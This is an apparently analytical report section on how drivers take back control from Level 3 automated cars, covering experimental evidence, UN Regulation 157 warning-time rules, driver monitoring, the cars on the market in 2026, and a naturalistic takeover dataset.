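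A 2018 experiment by Vlakveld and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. Fifty people played a tablet game in an automated driving simulator and received a request to take over as they approached each of eight latent hazards. Those who had 4 seconds before they had to drive looked at 29% of the hazards on average, and those who had 6 seconds looked at 47%, or about one and a half more of the eight hazards. Without figures for manual driving, it is unclear how many of the missed hazards they would also have missed if they had been driving all along.

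The 8 seconds that Samuel's drivers needed and the 15 seconds in Gothenburg are compatible because they measure different things. A driver can spot a latent hazard with one brief glance in the right direction while still spending more time than usual looking at the dashboard, so the 15 seconds is not a measure of how long a driver takes to become safe. Drivers may also need more than 8 seconds in some cars, since Samuel's drivers heard a tone, and a message on the instrument panel could delay the first useful look at the road.

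Neither figure translates directly into a crash risk. The hazards in Vlakveld's experiment never turned into emergencies, and a driver who misses a latent hazard loses the chance to slow down beforehand but may still brake in time if someone steps out. In the balloon-car experiment, drivers who got an early request generally started to brake earlier, even before the car in front moved aside, which left them more time to steer around the obstacle.

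### What the test-track hazards left out

In the Volvo test-track experiments, drivers met hazards within 15 seconds of the request to take over. The road-work cones appeared 5 to 6 seconds after the request. In the balloon-car experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues had the car in front start to move aside about 6 seconds after the late request and 15 seconds after the early one. Nobody hit anything, so drivers can avoid an obstacle even when, judging by the Gothenburg results, they are probably still looking at the road less than usual.

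But both hazards were straight ahead in the driver's own lane, and the car in front made an obvious movement that revealed them. A driver who looked forward at the right moment could see what was wrong and steer around it. Drivers had no other traffic to check for, so they could always move safely into the next lane.

Good steering would not be enough when a hazard requires the driver to look elsewhere, or to decide before anything visible happens. After leaving a motorway, a driver might fail to check for a cyclist at the end of the slip road. On the motorway, a driver who swerves neatly around debris could hit a car in the blind spot. A driver who watches only the car ahead could miss traffic slowing further on and have to brake much harder.

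No test-track experiment appears to have put a hazard of this kind in the first 15 seconds after a takeover request. Researchers could hide a soft pedestrian dummy behind a parked van and have participants reach the van 6, 10 or 15 seconds after the request. A manual group would pass the same van at the same speed. The dummy would stay hidden for some participants in each group, so that the researchers could see who looked at the van and slowed down without a visible reason. If drivers coming out of automation rarely looked at the van, they would need an earlier request or a display that kept their eyes on the road. If they looked as often as the manual group but did not slow down, they would have seen the van without recognising that it might hide a pedestrian.

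## Whether ordinary cars and drivers match the experiments

Drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments recovered under fairly favourable conditions. They got 9 to 18 seconds' warning, had practised taking over, and met a single obstacle in daylight at moderate speed. All worked for the carmaker. International rules effectively guarantee a warning of about 12 to 15 seconds before events known in advance, such as a motorway exit. They set no minimum warning for surprises, such as a load falling off a truck, but the car must then keep driving, and brake if necessary, until the driver takes over.

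There is almost no evidence from everyday use. Mercedes and BMW have stopped offering Level 3, China's two approved models are in pilot operation, and nobody appears to have published takeover times or crash rates from customers' Level 3 cars. A large dataset of real-world takeovers became available in November 2026, but it comes from assisted driving and includes no manual driving for comparison.

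### Conditions on the test track

| Test-track condition | Ordinary Level 3 driving | Probable bias in the test-track results |
|---|---|---|
| Request 9 to 18 s before the hazard | Similar before a motorway exit, possibly much later for a sudden obstacle | Too favourable if the real warning is shorter |
| Takeover practised beforehand | New owners may not have practised, while regular users know the buttons well | Too favourable for new owners, perhaps too harsh for regular users |
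| Daylight | Some systems also work at night | Too favourable |
| 50 to 70 km/h | Up to 60 or 95 km/h in the German cars, with up to 130 km/h permitted | Small in traffic jams, too favourable on fast motorways |
| One obstacle and an empty next lane | Traffic ahead, behind and alongside | Too favourable |
| Alert volunteers employed by the carmaker | Anyone with a licence, including people who are tired | Probably too favourable |

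Several of these conditions also made driving easier for the baseline group, so they may have prevented crashes without making the aftereffect look smaller. Darkness, for example, would increase the aftereffect only if it hindered drivers who had just taken over more than it hindered the baseline group, perhaps because their eyes were still adjusting after looking at a bright screen.

An empty adjacent lane is more likely to have hidden an aftereffect, because drivers who have just put down a phone are less likely than baseline drivers to know whether a car is beside them.

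The effect of recruiting employees is harder to judge. Employees may have understood the car better than most owners would and tried harder to do well. But they may also have trusted their employer's car more, which would make them slower to prepare. Volvo employees also took part in the assisted-driving tests in which 28% of drivers crashed, so working for the company does not guarantee that someone will drive safely in a test. Since the baseline drivers were employees too, recruiting employees probably affects the estimated crash risk more than the estimated aftereffect.

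Some careful drivers may hardly look away. In the Dutch study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, eight driving assessors received 88 takeover requests in traffic jams and took over another 43 times without being asked. They generally kept checking the traffic, although Level 3 automation allowed them to stop. However, their main task was to monitor the system, and the researchers asked them to think aloud, so they were probably much more attentive than ordinary commuters would be.

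### How early the car must warn its driver

The main international rules for Level 3 cars are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. Drivers can use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. The regulation originally limited the systems to 60 km/h, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that only those able to change lanes during a safe stop may go faster. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

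For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the request to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. Except after a severe failure, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning this safe stop. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s².

These rules imply a minimum time budget, although the regulation does not state one. A car at speed *v* travels 10*v* metres in the first 10 seconds and needs another *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop at deceleration *a*. Dividing the total by *v* gives a time budget of 10 + *v*/(2*a*) seconds. With *a* at 4 m/s², this gives:

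| Speed | Shortest time budget | Distance from the event |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 12.1 s | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 13.3 s | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 14.5 s | 524 m |

A car that brakes more gently has to give its warning earlier. The legal minimum therefore falls between the late and early requests in the balloon-car experiment. For planned events, the test-track timing seems realistic. That timing would be enough even for the slowest Volvo driver, who took 11.6 seconds, though at 60 km/h that driver would have half a second to spare if the car did not slow down.

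Unplanned events are situations that are unknown in advance but very likely to occur at some point. The regulation's examples include road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The car must give the request as soon as it detects the problem, so the time budget depends on how early its sensors can detect it. To give 9 seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle, the car would have to recognise it from 150 metres away at 60 km/h and from 325 metres at 130 km/h.

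A cut-out, in which the car in front moves aside and reveals an obstacle, could leave the driver much less time. In the balloon-car experiment, the researchers knew where the obstacle was, so the request to take over could come before the car in front moved aside. A real car without a radio message or an up-to-date map might not detect the obstacle until the car in front had moved. The driver would then get the request only when the hazard appeared, as in most simulator studies. The test-track results provide little evidence of how well drivers would cope with that.

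### If the driver does not respond

The main difference from those simulator studies is that the car must keep driving after asking the driver to take over. Under the United Nations regulation, it must also carry out an emergency manoeuvre if ordinary braking (below 5 m/s²) could no longer prevent a collision. It may then brake as hard as it can, or swerve if that is at least as safe.

A car can often stop itself in time when a distracted driver could not. To stop for an obstacle that appears 3 seconds ahead, a car that brakes immediately must decelerate at about 2.8 m/s² from 60 km/h, or 6.0 m/s² from 130 km/h. The first is ordinary firm braking, and the second is emergency braking that is possible on a dry road. This works only if the car recognises the obstacle, which the assisted cars in the Chengdu tests often failed to do.

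A driver who takes over too quickly can lose this protection, because the regulation allows the car to end an emergency manoeuvre if the driver switches the system off. A few drivers in Gothenburg switched it off without looking ahead. Doing that while the car is braking for an obstacle could be more dangerous than taking over slowly, though a separate automatic emergency brake might still help.

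The regulation requires some protection on the off switch to prevent accidental takeovers, such as a long press, a double press or two inputs at once. The car must also make sure the driver is in control of the steering. Volvo's two buttons are close to what the regulation describes, so the fumbling in the experiments could well happen in production cars. Drivers can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating while they hold the wheel.

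If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop with its hazard lights on. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its current lane. Stopping in a motorway lane protects the driver from the original hazard but creates a new one for the traffic behind.

### Checking that the driver can take over

A car that monitors its driver can rule out some of the worst cases before it requests a takeover. The United Nations regulation requires a takeover request when the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The car must also check that the driver is in a suitable position and able to respond. Within the last 30 seconds, it must have detected at least two signs that the driver can respond, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. Otherwise it must warn the driver and, if the driver does nothing, request a takeover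 within 15 seconds.

These limits allow a driver to be asleep for up to 45 seconds before the request, although a good system should notice much sooner. They also do little about distraction, since a person absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head. The car must switch off films and games on its built-in screens when it gives the request, but it has no control over a magazine or a handheld phone. Monitoring should therefore make extremely slow responses rarer without making the typical driver much better prepared.

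The United Nations has also written broader rules for automated driving. A UN committee adopted them in June 2026 as a new regulation, and another established a parallel Global Technical Regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries have to write the parallel regulation into their own law before it applies. The new regulation, numbered 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because a notice dated 30 July gave countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). It will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News (2026) had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

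AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a software company's summary, explains that the new rules distinguish between systems that need a person to take over and systems that do not. The first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. Regulation 157 follows much the same principle, but the new rules are not limited to cars that keep their lane on a motorway.

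China issued its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and the industry ministry published it on 4 August. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not to automated parking. 蔺 reports that the system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver, and that a Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over. Independent laboratories will test the cars on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

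The Chinese standard also requires manufacturers to explain what the system can do, where its limits are and when the driver's role changes. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards (2026)*, an unofficial guide, lists user training among the requirements. It also describes a draft traffic law that would require manufacturers to train owners and give them videos on emergency operation. Such training could make new owners more like the Volvo participants, who had practised. But training did little to prevent crashes in the assisted-driving tests, and owners may forget a lesson at the dealership long before their first urgent request to take over.

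### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

Hardly anyone can buy a new Level 3 car at the end of 2026. BMW dropped its system when it updated the 7 Series in spring, after Mercedes had done the same with the S-Class. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes both decisions to the technology's high cost and the few situations in which drivers can use it. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, while the Mercedes system worked at up to 95 km/h.

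The moderate speeds in the test-track experiments were therefore fairly realistic for the cars that people could buy, but the daylight was less so. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* advertised that the system worked reliably in the dark. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that Regulation 157 does not ban automated driving at night, in rain or through roadworks, and leaves each manufacturer to state the limits of its own system.

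China's two approved models are a Changan saloon, which can drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h, and an Arcfox saloon. TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025) describes pilot operation in designated areas of Chongqing and Beijing, where both cars stay in a single lane. TechInsights (2026) regards these as trials, not commercial launches. A Chinese official quoted in Ma's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) also cautioned that the approval was not a broad liberalisation.

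More cars with Level 3 driving may follow soon. Volkswagen has a permit to test it in the Chinese city of Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Huawei expects Level 3 to become common in 2027 (AutoTechInsight, *Huawei outlines Level 3-to-Level 4 autonomy rollout with 2026 low-speed pilots*). General Motors plans to introduce a system that lets drivers look away on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

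Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to have a data recorder that shows when the car or the driver was in control, and a similar Chinese requirement took effect in January 2026. Chinese courts can order manufacturers to hand over the recordings after a crash. But giving courts and crash investigators access does not make the recordings public for researchers to study. The closest public resource seems to be from L3Pilot, a European trial of automated cars, and it contains processed summaries instead of recordings of individual takeovers.

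Carmakers could learn far more from these recordings than from another small experiment. About 30,000 takeovers without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate was below 1 in 10,000. If 1,000 drivers each took over twice a day, they would reach that number in 15 days. But few of those takeovers would be followed by a hazard, so researchers would need to pick out the ones that were and compare them with manual driving in similar hazards.

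### Takeovers recorded in assisted driving

The best recent data from real traffic are in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). The dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, mostly in North America. Each recording runs from 10 seconds before the assistance switched off to 10 seconds after.

Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206 takeovers. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those 2,031, the smallest time to collision was lower in the 5 seconds after the switch-off than in the 5 seconds before it.

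A normal driver would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that drivers do badly after automation. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 8 seconds. The driver switches off the assistance by braking, and the brakes take a second to have much effect. By then the gap is 35 metres and the time to collision is 7 seconds. This takeover would count among the 78.5%, even though the driver reacted sensibly and had plenty of time left.

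The time to collision keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, the car must slow relative to the one ahead at more than *c*²/*s*, which is about 0.6 m/s² at the start of this example. Drivers need a moment to reach that rate in manual driving too. In the takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. In the 2,031 closing cases, Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds.

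The dataset has no manual baseline to show how much of the fall is normal. The takeovers are also not a random sample of driving, because drivers often intervene when a gap is closing too fast. Wang and Zhou found some evidence of this. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 of the takeovers and used it to estimate how a person would have driven just before the driver intervened. A takeover was more likely to follow when the assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted.

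That model cannot reveal an aftereffect either, because it is based on how people brake just after using assistance. If assistance made everyone brake late, late braking would count as normal in the model. Wang and Zhou do not claim an aftereffect, and acknowledge that the data cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

The timing also differs from a Level 3 handover. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. They had usually seen a problem and decided to deal with it, whereas a driver who is reading when a request sounds must first find out what the problem is.

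The dataset may also miss the worst failures in assisted driving, because a driver who waits for the car to act and hits something may never take over. The recordings came from openpilot, driver-assistance software that controlled the car in about a third of them and only logged the carmaker's own system in the rest. In September 2026, US regulators began investigating openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). These crashes resemble those on the Volvo track, but it is too early to say whether the drivers were waiting for the car to brake.

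Researchers could look for an aftereffect of assisted driving in recordings like these if they also had recordings of the same people driving manually. They would match takeovers with moments in manual driving when the driver began to brake at the same speed, gap and closing speed, then compare how hard the driver braked and how short the time to collision became. A shorter time to collision after assistance would be evidence of an aftereffect. To learn about drivers who are allowed to look away, they would need to make the same comparison in Level 3 cars.
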